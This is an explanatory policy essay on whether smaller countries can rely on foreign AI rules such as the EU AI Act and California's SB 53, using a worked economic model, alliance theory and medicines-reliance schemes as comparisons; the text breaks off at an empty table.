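# Free-Riding on Foreign AI Regulation as a National Strategy

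## How one country's rules can protect people in another

Free-riding on foreign AI regulation means being protected by another jurisdiction's rules for AI companies without sharing the cost of making and enforcing them. Some governments do this deliberately, while others do it only because they have not got round to legislating.

A country's citizens may be tolerably well protected from AI harms even if its parliament has done nothing. Suppose a country of five million people has no large AI company, and its students, nurses and tax officials use a chatbot trained by a San Francisco firm that sells the same chatbot in Paris and Berlin. No official in the country has tested the model, and no local law entitles one to ask for the firm's own test results. If the model could be coaxed into helping a stranger break into a hospital network, the damage would fall on people who had no part in any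 decision about the model. But the firm is bound by California's safety statute, SB 53, at home and by the EU's AI Act as a condition of selling in Europe. It also has customers to keep and lawsuits to avoid.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies often deploy AI systems far from where they built them, and that the harm may occur there too. In *Global AI Governance*, Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer distinguish the few developer states, chiefly the United States and China, from the deployer states, where businesses adapt models made by others. They argue that a deployer state can police these local businesses well enough because they are numerous, are within reach of its courts and have rivals who want the law to apply to everyone. Foreign developers are much harder to reach, since only a handful of "regulatory oligarchs" can enforce their rules abroad, and local measures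 cannot remove every risk that starts with the developer. They advise the other states to band together in international standards bodies, where each national member usually has one vote. That takes years and staff, while relying on a bigger regulator requires neither.

### The terms

The lead regulator is the jurisdiction whose rules other countries count on, and a relying country is one that counts on those rules instead of its own. Reliance is broader than free-riding because it includes any use of another regulator's rules, reports or decisions, whether or not the user gives something back.

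Medicines agencies have the most developed account of using foreign regulators' work. Under the definition the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted, which Sillo (2024) presented to device regulators, an authority practises reliance when it gives "significant weight" to assessments from elsewhere but still makes the decision itself and is responsible for it. Recognition goes further because a legal provision gives a foreign regulator's decision effect at home without a second assessment. According to the consultation draft of WHO's *Good reliance practices in regulatory decision-making for medical products* (2020), a country can grant recognition unilaterally, or two countries can agree on it once each is satisfied that the other's system is equivalent.

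Reliance becomes free-riding when an agency contributes nothing in return. WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) encourages agencies to rely on each other's work so that they can concentrate on what no foreign agency will do for them, such as watching for side effects and inspecting local factories. An agency that does this work and shares its findings is contributing, while one that accepts foreign approvals and stops its own inspections is free-riding. An earlier draft of the WHO guidance warned against adopting reliance simply to shrink the regulator.

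Spillover is the share of a rule's protection that reaches people outside the jurisdiction that made it. Spillover is nearly complete when a rule leads a San Francisco firm to repair a dangerous flaw in the one model it runs worldwide, but a rule that lets Californians sue the firm gives people abroad nothing. Geofencing, or offering a product, feature or safeguard in some places but not others, can cut spillover to zero. Withholding, a form of geofencing in which a developer delays a product in a jurisdiction or keeps it out altogether, burdens the lead regulator's own residents.

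Where spillover is high, oversight resembles what economists call a public good, because one country's use of it leaves no less for the others and nobody can easily exclude them. The world tends to get less of a public good than would be best for all jurisdictions taken together, which is called underprovision. The amount of oversight depends on both stringency, which is how demanding a rule is, and coverage, which is how many people it protects.

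Frontier oversight is the set of rules, tests, incident reports and enforcement directed at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes the risks this oversight usually targets as help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks, mass persuasion, and loss of control of the AI. Governments tend to apply it to a few rich companies and add it to ordinary law in areas such as housing and consumer protection. A country can therefore regulate its own hospitals' use of AI heavily and still free-ride on other countries' frontier oversight.

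### Four channels

The most familiar case is a firm selling the same product everywhere. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* recounts that many websites showed the EU's cookie consent request to all their visitors because a separate process for Europeans was not worth the trouble. Legislatures elsewhere did not have to act, but they also cannot stop a firm that changes its mind.

A rule can also require companies to publish information, and SB 53 works largely in this way. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how California should implement the statute, describes the bargain behind the law, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies check their claims. Once a developer has published its safety framework, the document that sets out how it handles severe risks, an official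 in the small country can read it as easily as one in Sacramento, though someone there does have to read it. Confidential disclosure is less useful abroad, because other governments learn nothing from an incident report sent only to a state agency until that agency passes it on.

Other rules change how a developer builds the model or secures it. If a law leads the firm to lock down its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), they become harder for anyone to steal, and the small country benefits no matter which version of the chatbot its citizens use. Changes made early in development also tend to reach other countries because it is harder to maintain a separate version without them. Before the AI Act became law, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) argued in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that a developer who wants both a compliant and a non-compliant version may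 have to split them at the start, which they call "early forking", and then maintain two sets of technology in parallel. By contrast, the developer can probably switch off a filter on top of the finished model country by country at little cost.

In the remaining channel, the relying country's own regulator adopts the foreign decision. For example, it might allow hospitals to buy any model that has passed a named foreign evaluation. This is cheap and has legal force, but it works only if the product sold at home is the same one the foreign regulator examined. Under WHO's draft, medicines agencies confirm this by comparing composition, strength and manufacturing process. The same check is harder for a chatbot that its developer updates every few weeks and may configure differently for each market.

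Copying a foreign statute takes more work than accepting a foreign decision. Bologa's *Burying the Brussels Effect* reports that Norway is writing the EU AI Act into its own legislation, while Switzerland has declined to replicate it and will adjust existing laws instead. Norway relies on Europe for the text but does the work of applying it, so it is not free-riding.

This protection is different from the extraterritorial reach of EU law. Some EU statutes, including the AI Act, bind companies outside the EU for the effects of their conduct inside it, as Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* explains. A European regulator can therefore regulate a developer in San Francisco, but this gives no rights to a nurse in a small country outside the EU.

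### Bradford's conditions

*The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) named the tendency of firms and governments outside the EU to follow EU rules. The effect is de facto when firms follow the rules for business reasons and de jure when governments write similar rules into their own law. The de facto effect often leads to the de jure one, because exporters that already comply lobby for their domestic competitors to face the same burden.

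*Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) lists five conditions for the effect. The jurisdiction needs a market that firms cannot afford to leave. An EU directive on toxic metals and recyclable parts in cars hardly affected American carmakers, who sold almost nothing in Europe, but Korean and Japanese carmakers followed it. The jurisdiction also needs the expertise to write rules and the power to shut offenders out. It needs the political will to be strict, since a firm that wants a single standard has to meet the toughest one. Finally, it must regulate something that will not move away when rules tighten, such as sales to European consumers, rather than capital, which may leave. These four conditions secure compliance inside the market but do not by themselves protect people outside it.

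The rule spreads abroad through the fifth condition, non-divisibility, which holds when the firm finds it impractical or too expensive to serve markets separately. Bradford (2021) says this condition "does the most analytical work" in *The European Union in a globalised world*, an interview about her book on the subject.

Sometimes the law prevents a company from following different rules in different markets. In 2001 the European Commission blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, which the American authorities had already cleared. That ended the deal worldwide, because two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. The obstacle can also be technical. When Bradford wrote, Google had trouble isolating the data it collected in Europe, so it adjusted its global operations to European privacy standards. More often, the reason is the cost of maintaining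 separate standards. After the EU passed REACH, its chemicals regulation, Dow announced that its whole output would comply, wherever it was sold, and Estée Lauder used a single safety standard for 95% of its production. Some firms could apply different standards but choose not to, because they fear customers elsewhere would think they matter less than Europeans.

How easily producers can separate goods for different markets is a matter of degree, as American grain shows. A farmer can grow genetically modified maize for the home market and another variety for Europe, but must keep the two apart from planting onwards, guard against drifting pollen, and use separate equipment, storage and shipping containers. Some farmers gave up and planted only varieties the EU had approved.

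A firm keeps to one version of its product when the saving from not running two exceeds the extra profit it could make under laxer rules elsewhere. When dividing markets is cheap, one country's rules don't change what the firm does in others. Carmakers fit different emissions technology for different regions, film distributors put region codes on DVDs, and multinationals pay local wages. Dividing markets can also become easier over time. Bradford remarked in 2014 that technical obstacles to it give companies a reason to invent ways round them, and by 2021 she listed geo-blocking, which restricts an online service by the user's location, among the threats to the spread of rules across borders.

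AI models are hard to place on this scale, because training a separate model for each market would be very expensive, while changing what a finished model does for users in one country is closer to setting a DVD region code. Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively expected a de facto effect for parts of the AI Act. They thought it likely for medical devices and some systems for managing workers, and unlikely for credit scoring, which is a more regional business. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, is more doubtful. He thinks regulators facing such an uncertain technology will borrow from one another piecemeal, and that the Act is too procedural and open-ended to become the world's template. A relying country doesn't need other regulators to copy the Act, provided the developer ships it the same model it supplies in Europe. Crum also questions whether a few giants will go on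 dominating the market, which matters more to a relying country because a developer with hardly any European customers would be in the position of the American carmakers.

Bradford sees this as an opportunity for countries with weaker agencies to outsource regulation to a more experienced one. ITIF, a think tank critical of the EU's approach, objects in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) that people end up living under rules they had no democratic part in making. The objection also applies to a country that free-rides willingly, because it cannot amend a foreign rule that suits its hospitals badly.

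### Strategy or mere inaction

A country with no rules for frontier AI may be relying on foreign ones deliberately, or may simply not have written any. Its citizens get the same protection either way, at least until something changes. Only a government that knows which foreign safeguards it depends on has reason to notice when the lead regulator weakens them or a developer starts applying them only in countries that require them.

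*Inaction and public policy* (McConnell and 't Hart 2019) sorts government inaction into five types. Inaction is calculated when policymakers judge that the drawbacks of acting outweigh the benefits or that the issue needs time, and ideological when they believe the state should stay out. It is imposed when opponents can block a bill, reluctant when policymakers lack money or tools, and inadvertent when nobody saw the problem. Strategic free-riding belongs to the calculated type. But McConnell and 't Hart warn that the motive for inaction is usually open to dispute, and a minister whose bill died in committee has a strong incentive to claim that inaction was the plan.

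Documents are a better guide than motives to whether a government is deliberately relying on foreign AI rules. The weakest evidence is a statement by a minister or in a strategy paper that foreign rules will protect the country's residents, because such statements are easy to make and officials can write them after the fact. An official analysis of what the AI Act or SB 53 does for those residents, and where its protection stops, is better evidence because it takes time to produce. The strongest evidence is a legal instrument that refers to the foreign rules, such as a statute that accepts a foreign evaluation or an agreement that gives officials access to another regulator's findings. Medicines agencies already face a similar expectation under WHO's draft, which says they should publish a reliance strategy and explain why they chose a particular foreign authority.

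The reasons a government gives also matter. According to Bologa, the Swiss authorities stress compatibility with the EU so as not to penalise Swiss firms. This concern about trade does not show that they rely on the EU to keep Swiss users safe. A government that fails all three tests may still be free-riding if its people benefit from the spillover and it contributes nothing to it, but it cannot claim to have chosen to free-ride.

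### The rules on offer

As of December 2026, rules on frontier AI come mainly from the EU, three American states and China. The EU's rules on AI models became enforceable in August (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026), and by late November the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's has been in force since January, New York's requires developers to register by 1 January 2027, and Illinois's starts in 2027 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). China's internet regulator published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September,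 extending it to AI agents and open-source models (Mills, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, 2026).

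## When relying on foreign rules pays: a worked model

Rules for frontier AI developers are in force in Europe and California, and a government that has none must decide whether to write its own. The foreign rules already give its people some protection, so the government has to weigh how much more a domestic regime would add against its cost. A small model with made-up numbers shows how the answer depends on this spillover.

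### Three countries and the price of a regime

Suppose a leader, a middle country and a small country value full oversight of frontier developers at 100, 40 and 10 respectively, perhaps in billions of dollars of harm avoided each year. A regime, meaning laws, staff and a testing laboratory, costs 30 in each country, because examining a model takes much the same expertise whether five million or 300 million people use it.

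The leader regulates, since 100 is more than 30, and the other two get a share of that protection free. At a spillover of one half, the middle country gets 20. A regime of its own would raise its protection to the full 40, a gain of 20 at a cost of 30, so it is better off without one. In general, a country adds its own regime to the leader's only if

value × (1 − spillover) > cost

| Spillover | Leader's protection | Middle country's protection | Small country's protection | Who has a regime |
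|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 10 | Leader |
| 0.5 | 100 | 20 | 5 | Leader |
| 0 | 100 | 40 | 0 | Leader and middle country |

Partial geofencing leaves the middle country with the least protection. The country legislates only when spillover is below one quarter, because only then would its own regime add protection worth more than the 30 it costs. Suppose developers apply their safeguards in fewer and fewer places and spillover falls from 1 to 0.3. The country loses 28 of its 40 in protection, but restoring it would cost 30, so its government is right to do nothing at every step. After subtracting the cost of the regime, the country gets 40 with no geofencing, 20 with partial geofencing and 10 with complete geofencing. Under complete geofencing it legislates and is fully protected, but its net benefit is the lowest of the three.

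The small country never legislates, because a regime could bring it at most 10.

### Who goes first

Nothing so far guarantees that the leader regulates first, and at full spillover the middle country could equally be the one to do it. If the leader did nothing, the middle country would regulate, because its benefit of 40 exceeds the cost of 30. The leader would then get 100, instead of the 70 it keeps after costs when it regulates. The middle country gets 10 if it regulates and 40 if the leader does. Each does better when the other regulates, so each waits.

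Waiting carries the risk that neither government regulates. Suppose each must decide without knowing what the other will do, and leaves its choice partly to chance. In equilibrium, the leader regulates 25% of the time and the middle country 70%. Each then expects the same payoff from waiting as from acting, which is 70 for the leader (100 × 0.7) and 10 for the middle country (40 × 0.25). Neither regulates 22.5% of the time, although a single regime would cost 30 and be worth 150 to the three countries combined. Real governments don't choose at random, but they do hold back. *Transnational Enforcement Leadership and the World Police Paradox* (Verdier, 2024) is a legal study of why some states police cross-border wrongdoing on everyone's behalf. Verdier notes that a potential leader may refrain from acting in the hope that others will, and thinks this is most likely where several powerful states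 could each do the job.

The waiting game is less of a worry between a very large country and a middle-sized one. The leader loses 100 for each year without rules and the middle country only 40, so the leader has more reason to regulate first. The middle country's rules would probably have less effect abroad, since a developer can leave a small market more easily than rebuild its product for it. Geofencing also shortens the wait by reducing spillover. Once spillover falls below 0.7, the leader gains more than 30 by regulating even if the middle country already has. A long wait is easier to imagine between the EU and the United States, which are closer in size.

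Sometimes no government acts even though one of them would gain by it. The legal scholar William Buzbee called this a regulatory commons in *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003). When many governments could deal with a problem and none is clearly responsible for it, campaigners don't know whom to press, and an official who ignores the problem attracts little blame. The leader's benefit of 100 goes to its residents, so a politician who expects little credit for it may act as if it were worth much less.

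### How strict the leader makes its rules

Regimes can also differ in stringency, *x*. A country's benefit is its value times *x*, and the cost is *x*²/2, so each additional unit of stringency costs more than the last. At stringency *x*, the next unit costs about *x* and is worth 100 to the leader's residents, so the leader tightens its rule until *x* reaches 100.

The leader ignores what the rule is worth abroad. At full spillover, each unit of stringency is worth 100 + 40 + 10 to the three countries together, so the best rule for all of them would have a stringency of 150. At a spillover of one half, the foreign benefits shrink to 20 and 5, and the joint optimum is 125. If the rule is geofenced so that spillover is zero, the joint optimum is 100, which is what the leader picks, because there are no foreign benefits to ignore. Geofencing therefore removes the shortfall in stringency but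 leaves the other two countries uncovered.

The two shortages can be compared by total benefits minus costs. At full spillover, the leader's rule is worth 10,000 to the three countries combined, out of a possible 11,250. At zero spillover, it is worth 5,000, all of it to the leader. The other two countries add another 850 if they can write rules of 40 and 10 without first paying for a whole regime, which brings the total to 5,850. In this model, lost coverage reduces the total far more than lost stringency does.

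That ordering depends on the leader having two thirds of the total benefit. If outsiders together valued oversight more than twice as much as the leader did, lax rules would cause the bigger loss. The United States could be such a leader. Verdier makes the common assumption that a country benefits in proportion to its share of world output, and he puts the US share at about 24%. On these assumptions, the United States would choose about a quarter of the stringency that would be best for the world.

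When developers withhold products, the leader sets even weaker rules. Suppose developers respond to strict rules by delaying products in the leader's market, as Apple and Meta have done in Europe, and each unit of stringency deprives the leader's residents of services worth 20 to them. A unit is now worth only 80 to them, so the leader chooses a stringency of 80. The relying countries lose a fifth of their protection, even though developers withheld no products from them. The threat of withholding would have the same effect on a regulator who believed it.

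### Small allies and large ones

Economists first worked out this reasoning for military alliances. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) asked why NATO's smaller members spent a lower share of their incomes on defence than its larger ones, even though the European members were nearer the front line than the United States. Their model has two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, that face the same costs. Big Atlantis buys defence until another unit is no longer worth the price to it. That is already more than Little Atlantis would have bought alone, so Little Atlantis buys none. The outcome is less extreme if free protection makes Little Atlantis feel richer and it spends part of that gain on defence, but Big Atlantis still pays more than its share.

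Olson and Zeckhauser's evidence was a table of fourteen NATO members in 1964. The correlation between a country's rank by national income and its rank by the share of that income spent on defence was 0.49, which is statistically significant but moderate. The United States spent 9% and Luxembourg 1.7%. Portugal, one of the poorest members, spent 7.7%, but Olson and Zeckhauser point out that its forces were fighting an independence movement in Angola, which served a national goal while perhaps also strengthening the alliance. The free-rider reading of NATO is still contested. *Lumpy Goods and Cheap Riders* (2008) sets out the evidence against it and argues that even its meaning is in doubt.

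The Portuguese case matters for AI because a country's own regime may provide benefits that foreign rules cannot. An AI testing laboratory can also advise hospitals and the army, or train engineers whom local firms want to hire. At a spillover of one half, the middle country's regime falls 10 short of paying for itself, so side benefits worth more than 10 would make it worthwhile. Mistrust can also justify a domestic regime. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded, paradoxically, that allies who are suspicious of one another may maintain larger forces, because each wants some of its own. A government that doubts the lead regulator's commitment will last has a similar reason to keep its own experts.

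Small allies also have more bargaining power. A large ally that carried out a threat to stop contributing would hurt itself most, and even if the threat worked, it would gain only the small ally's small contribution. In most alliances, it also cannot credibly threaten to leave one member undefended. AI differs from defence here because a developer can switch off a safeguard in individual countries. A lead regulator could, in principle, let developers do that in countries that contribute nothing.

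Olson and Zeckhauser also describe a solution, which is to divide the cost of each additional unit of stringency among countries in proportion to how much they benefit from it. In the three-country example, the leader would pay two thirds, the middle country four fifteenths and the small country one fifteenth. Each would then independently choose a stringency of 150, and none would have a reason to wait. A testing institute that several governments fund by such a formula would come close to this. The main difficulty is that countries have a reason to understate what oversight is worth to them, since doing so would reduce their share of the cost.

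### Best shots, weakest links and sums

In Olson and Zeckhauser's model, contributions add up. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) showed that how much underprovision occurs depends on this assumption. Under a weakest-link rule, everybody gets the smallest contribution, so underprovision is milder than when contributions add up, because a country that cuts its own effort cuts its own protection. Under a best-shot rule, everybody gets the largest single contribution, so underprovision is worse, because a country loses nothing by stopping once another is doing more. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, with volunteers who chose their contributions in sequence. The results strongly confirmed the pattern, with the least free-riding for weakest-link goods and the most for best-shot ones.

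Barrett (2007), in *Why Cooperate?*, applies the same distinction to global problems. One country or a small group can deflect an asteroid. Eradicating polio depends on the countries that do least, and slowing climate change depends on the combined efforts of all countries.

Frontier oversight has parts of each kind. Repairing a flaw in a model that its developer runs worldwide is close to a best-shot good, because the strictest effective rule determines the protection everyone gets. A laxer rule in a relying country adds nothing, which is a reasonable argument for relying. Such a country could do more good by helping the leader. Verdier draws on economic work showing that transfers to the supplier of a best-shot good can leave the whole world better off, even when the money goes from poorer countries to a rich one.

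Keeping model weights secure is closer to a weakest-link good, since a thief needs only one badly guarded copy. If a developer stores its weights in data centres in four countries, strict rules in three of them do little to prevent theft when the fourth has weak rules. A government that hosts one of these data centres therefore cannot leave security to foreign regulators. Incident reports are different, because each country's reports add to the total evidence. A regulator that collects them in a language few foreign officials read may find failures that others have missed, and the world loses that knowledge if the country relies on foreign regulators instead.

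Verdier considers whether cross-border crime is also a weakest-link problem, because criminals can move to the laxest country. He thinks this sometimes happens, but that the main enforcing state can often shut down a scheme with little help from the host country, so he places enforcement closer to the best-shot type. For AI, this holds only while the developer is within a strict regulator's reach. Once an open-weight model is released, anyone can download and alter it, so a regulator can no longer insist on a filter.

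### Where the harm happens

Some harm falls on the person using the product, such as a patient who takes a wrong dose on a chatbot's advice or a job applicant rejected by a biased screening tool. Protection against such harm depends on which version of the product the local user gets. Geofencing can remove that protection completely without the leader's own residents noticing.

Other harm crosses borders no matter where the product is sold. In the hospital attack imagined earlier, the harm depends on which version the attacker can get, and the attacker may live in a third country. If a developer applies a filter only in Europe, a criminal elsewhere can use the unfiltered version against a hospital in Lyon. Geofencing then exposes the leader's own people, so the leader has a selfish reason to forbid it.

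To see how strong that reason is, suppose that 30 of the leader's 100 comes from stopping attacks launched from abroad. A rule that binds developers only at home is then worth 70 a unit, so the leader would set its stringency at 70. A rule that also covers what they offer abroad is worth the full 100. The leader would prefer the wider rule, which also protects the other two countries. It would struggle to carry out a threat to leave non-payers unprotected, because users in those countries could attack it. One would therefore expect lead regulators to push for worldwide safeguards against cyber and biological misuse and to leave consumer protection local.

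Reliance is therefore safer for catastrophic risks than for everyday ones. This fits the advice of Hacker and colleagues that deployer states should police their own businesses, which cause much of the everyday harm. But when harm crosses borders, having the safer version of a product at home doesn't protect a country if people elsewhere can get a more dangerous one. For this kind of harm, the relying country's spillover depends on whichever of the developer's markets has the loosest rules.

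### Why some governments lead anyway

Verdier works through an example that resembles the three-country model. A gang of cybercriminals does $10 of harm to each of twenty countries, and any of them could break it up for $40. None does, although the world would gain $160. If one country instead suffers $50 of harm, a quarter of the total, it acts, and the others get $150 of benefit for free. If breaking up the gang costs $60, however, no country acts. Having a leader therefore gets jobs costing up to $50 done, but not those costing between $50 and $200, unless the countries share the bill.

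A leader also collects private rewards. American authorities have taken more than $17 billion in penalties from global banks, many of them foreign. Verdier thinks the chance to turn a country's own laws and preferences into global standards matters even more. Leaders also start with lower costs, because they already have prosecutors and investigators for domestic purposes and may control hubs that everyone uses, such as payment networks. Practice makes each further case cheaper. In AI, different governments hold these advantages. California has the developers within its borders, while the EU has an enforcement staff and a large market, and stands to gain if its rules become the template.

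A government that hosts the industry also has a reason to regulate it lightly. Guzman (2004), in *The Case for International Antitrust*, shows this for competition law. A country whose firms sell mostly abroad bears all of their lost profits from strict rules but counts only the benefit to its own consumers, so it chooses laxer rules than it would without trade. A country that mostly imports chooses stricter ones, provided it can enforce them against foreign firms. On this reasoning, Europe should want stricter AI rules than the United States, whose firms sell chatbots to much of the world. This is a problem for a country that relies on foreign rules, because the government with the most direct power over the developers has the weaker motive to use it.

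Some countries go further than passive free-riding and compete by offering lax rules. *Extraterritorial Financial Regulation* (Coffee, 2014) describes this in banking. Every country wants a stable financial system and would rather others paid for it. Some also profit by hosting lightly regulated trading, in what Coffee calls "financial casinos", because most of the damage from a crash falls elsewhere. The insurer AIG took on enormous risks through an unregulated British subsidiary, and when it neared collapse in 2008 the American government provided $182.5 billion in support. Coffee concludes that only the big financial powers, which bear the losses, have the right incentives to write the rules. He wants the United States and the EU to agree on standards and then bar their own institutions from trading in markets that fall short.

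A country that merely buys AI services benefits from foreign protection without helping to provide it, but it does not reduce anyone else's protection, so it is not a casino in Coffee's sense. A country that attracts developers or data centres by promising light rules is much closer to one. It should expect lead regulators to respond as Coffee recommends, by restricting what their own firms may do there.

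### What developers do in response

The model treats spillover as a given number, but developers choose it. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe AI regulation as a game in which a government decides whether to regulate and companies then comply or evade. The government can step up enforcement or tolerate the evasion, and companies can also leave the market. They see four possible international outcomes, three of which correspond roughly to levels of spillover. Spillover is near 1 if companies apply the strictest standard everywhere, as in the Brussels effect, and near 0 if every country insists on its own version. It falls in between, where the middle country fares worst, if many local regimes coexist and companies exploit some of the gaps. The fourth outcome is harmonisation, in which governments agree on common rules.

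They consider a Brussels effect for AI unlikely in the short to medium term and expect countries to keep control where it matters most to them while cooperating selectively. They wrote in 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted AI laws, so there are more American rules than they had reason to expect. Their doubt about spillover still holds, because a developer can comply in those states without following the same rules in Jakarta. The underlying journal article, *AI regulation* (2025), describes governments as facing a trade-off between arbitrage, where companies exploit the differences between regimes, and fragmentation, where companies must build a separate product for each regime. It suggests that clubs of like-minded countries may try to escape this trade-off.

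The middle country's own regime is worth 40 only if developers stay in its market and comply. If there were a one-in-four chance that they would leave and withdraw their product, the regime's expected value would fall to 30, the same as its cost, even before counting the lost services. The middle country would then rely on the leader at any spillover above zero. Big markets can take this risk more easily than small ones, which gives small countries another reason to leave rule-making to others.

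### Good, suitable and enforced

So far the model has counted each unit of foreign protection in full, but a relying country gets the full amount only if the foreign rule is good, suits local needs and is enforced.

A lead regulator can make a rule that is too strict. Guzman notes that a firm operating in two strict jurisdictions must follow the toughest parts of both, which may add up to more regulation than either wanted. A country that relies on foreign rules gets the same combination. If a safeguard also removes something useful, such as frank answers about contraception or drug use, the foreign rule can do people there more harm than good.

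It is harder to notice when foreign rules don't suit a country's needs. Guzman describes small countries that free-ride on American and European competition law. This often works for worldwide mergers, such as General Electric and Honeywell, but not when the harm is large in poor countries and small in rich ones. A drug company with a monopoly on a treatment for a tropical disease may never attract a Western regulator's attention. The AI equivalent might be a model that refuses dangerous requests in English but complies with them in a language with two million speakers. Verdier observes that a country has every reason to act when wrongdoing hurts it alone, so a government should not expect a foreign regulator to fix a problem that only its own people have.

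Companies can also meet the foreign standard only where they must. According to Guzman, a firm with worldwide market power can charge more elsewhere than it does in the United States and Europe, and neither regulator has reason to object as long as its own consumers pay a fair price. He cites evidence that firms have done this. AI companies can do the same with safeguards by geofencing them, so that they apply only in countries that require them.

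Of the model's assumptions, a relying country has the least control over enforcement. Lancieri and colleagues contend that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator and so blocked enforcement of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. If a foreign AI rule met the same fate, a country relying on it would get only the protection of a lax rule, however strict the text.

These weaknesses multiply. Suppose 80% of a foreign rule's protection reaches the middle country, 60% of that addresses harms its people face, and the lead regulator enforces half of what it promises. The effective spillover is then 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24, just under the one-quarter threshold, so the middle country should now write its own rules, even though it nominally receives most of the leader's protection.

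The same discount applies to the middle country's own regime, however. If that regime would be only 80% effective, perhaps because its officials cannot compel a developer in San Francisco to hand over test results, it is worth 32, or 2 after costs. The weak foreign rule is still worth 9.6 and costs the country nothing. Reliance can thus remain the better choice for the middle country even when three quarters of the protection is missing.

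## Medicines: accepting another regulator's approval

Medicines regulators face the middle country's choice whenever a company applies to sell a drug that another agency has already approved. They can review the drug from the beginning, or rely on the foreign review and do less themselves. Several governments have written the second option into law, listing the agencies they trust and setting conditions on what they will accept.

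### What a drug regulator produces

A company that wants to sell a medicine sends the regulator a dossier, often thousands of pages long, with its trial results and a description of how it makes the product. Officials judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks, whether batches will be consistent in quality and whether the factories are sound. Once the medicine is on sale, they collect reports of side effects, test samples and organise recalls.

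The judgement on the dossier is the easiest part of an approval for another agency to reuse, because a trial result is the same whoever reads it. The New Zealand Ministry of Health's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025) lists exceptions, including vaccines, whose value depends on which diseases circulate locally, and drugs that may carry a particular risk for people with genes common in one population.

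One country's factory inspections are also fairly useful to others. WHO has published guidance on accepting another agency's inspection documents instead of visiting a plant. New Zealand, which imports most of its medicines, accepts inspections by several foreign regulators. Bollyky and Kesselheim (2020), in *Reputation and Authority*, cite independent assessments that even the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cannot oversee the growing volume of drug imports without making more use of foreign agencies.

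Local regulators do most of the monitoring after a medicine goes on sale. A foreign regulator's approval does not protect patients from a bad batch in a local pharmacy. In 2022 more than 200 children died after taking contaminated cough medicine in countries without effective controls, such as Indonesia and The Gambia.

An approval also covers only a specific product. The New Zealand Ministry of Health gives the example of a ten-pack of one strength of Sudafed tablets from named manufacturers. Companies often supply different versions of a medicine to different countries, and part of the regulator's job is to make sure New Zealand doesn't receive batches that bigger markets have rejected.

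### Britain, Switzerland and New Zealand

In January 2024, Britain replaced its reliance on EU approvals with a wider scheme. *International Recognition Procedure*, guidance from the British medicines regulator (the MHRA), allows a company to base its application on an approval from Australia, Canada, the EU and its associated states, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland or the United States. The product must have the same ingredients and form as the one approved abroad. The company submits every version of the foreign assessment report, lists any differences between the foreign and British dossiers, and declares whether another of the listed regulators has refused the drug.

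The MHRA then follows one of two timetables. Recognition A takes 60 days and is open to medicines whose foreign approval is at most two years old and whose manufacturing process has not changed. Recognition B takes 110 days, accepts approvals up to ten years old, and can pause for up to 60 days while the company answers questions. More than twenty circumstances move an application to Recognition B, including a new type of active substance, a main trial without a comparison group, or a conditional foreign approval. The agency can still reject an application. *UK's MHRA approves first drug under international recognition procedure* (Eglovitch, 2024) reported that the first approval went to Xgeva, Amgen's bone cancer drug, in March 2024. The head of the scheme told Citeline's *UK's International Recognition Procedure* that companies using an EU approval can expect a decision within 60 days,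 while others may wait longer.

Switzerland's regulator, Swissmedic, weighs foreign test results instead of adopting foreign decisions. Article 13 of the Swiss medicines law, as reproduced in droit-bilingue.ch's *Federal Act of 15 December 2000 on Medicinal Products and Medical Devices* (2000), provides that where a country with equivalent controls has authorised a medicine, the test results "shall be taken into account". Swissmedic requires the same dossier that the foreign agency saw and the same wording for the condition that the drug treats. It usually also imposes any requirements that the company has yet to meet abroad. For new active substances, the reduced review is mainly for treatments of rare diseases, though Swissmedic extended it in 2020 to some products against dangerous infections.

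This makes Article 13 a minor route for new drugs. According to Swissmedic's *Authorisations of human medicinal products with a new active substance* (2026), 8 of the 40 new active substances authorised in 2025 came through reliance, down from 12 of 46 the year before. The median Article 13 application took 391 days, against 480 for the standard procedure, so the foreign work saved about three months. The gain is larger for familiar substances that involve no innovation, for which Swissmedic's *Benchmarking study 2025* (2026) found Article 13 a third faster than the standard procedure. Swissmedic's *Changes to the guidance document Time limits for authorisation applications* (2026) shortens the agency's time limits for this group by a further 195 days.

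New Zealand already had a route that requires one foreign approval, and about half of its approvals use it. These applications took 116 working days on average in 2024/25, compared with 216 for a full review, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Health's *Stage 2 Cost Recovery Impact Statement* (2026). The parties that formed a government in 2023 promised a decision within 30 days for any medicine that two trusted regulators had approved. The resulting rules came into force on 3 July 2026.

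*Verification Pathway for New Medicine Applications* (2026), a guideline from New Zealand's regulator, Medsafe, requires full approvals no more than four years old from two of seven recognised agencies. The list of agencies matches Britain's, except that it includes Britain instead of Japan and counts only EU approvals made through the central procedure. The medicine must be identical in all material respects to the one approved abroad, and no recognised agency may have rejected it over quality, safety or efficacy. Gene therapies, blood products and new medicines solely for children or pregnant people need an ordinary review. After a paperwork check of up to ten working days, Medsafe has 30 working days to decide and may ask one round of questions. If the two foreign agencies approved different wording, Medsafe generally adopts the more restrictive version.

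| Route | Foreign approvals needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
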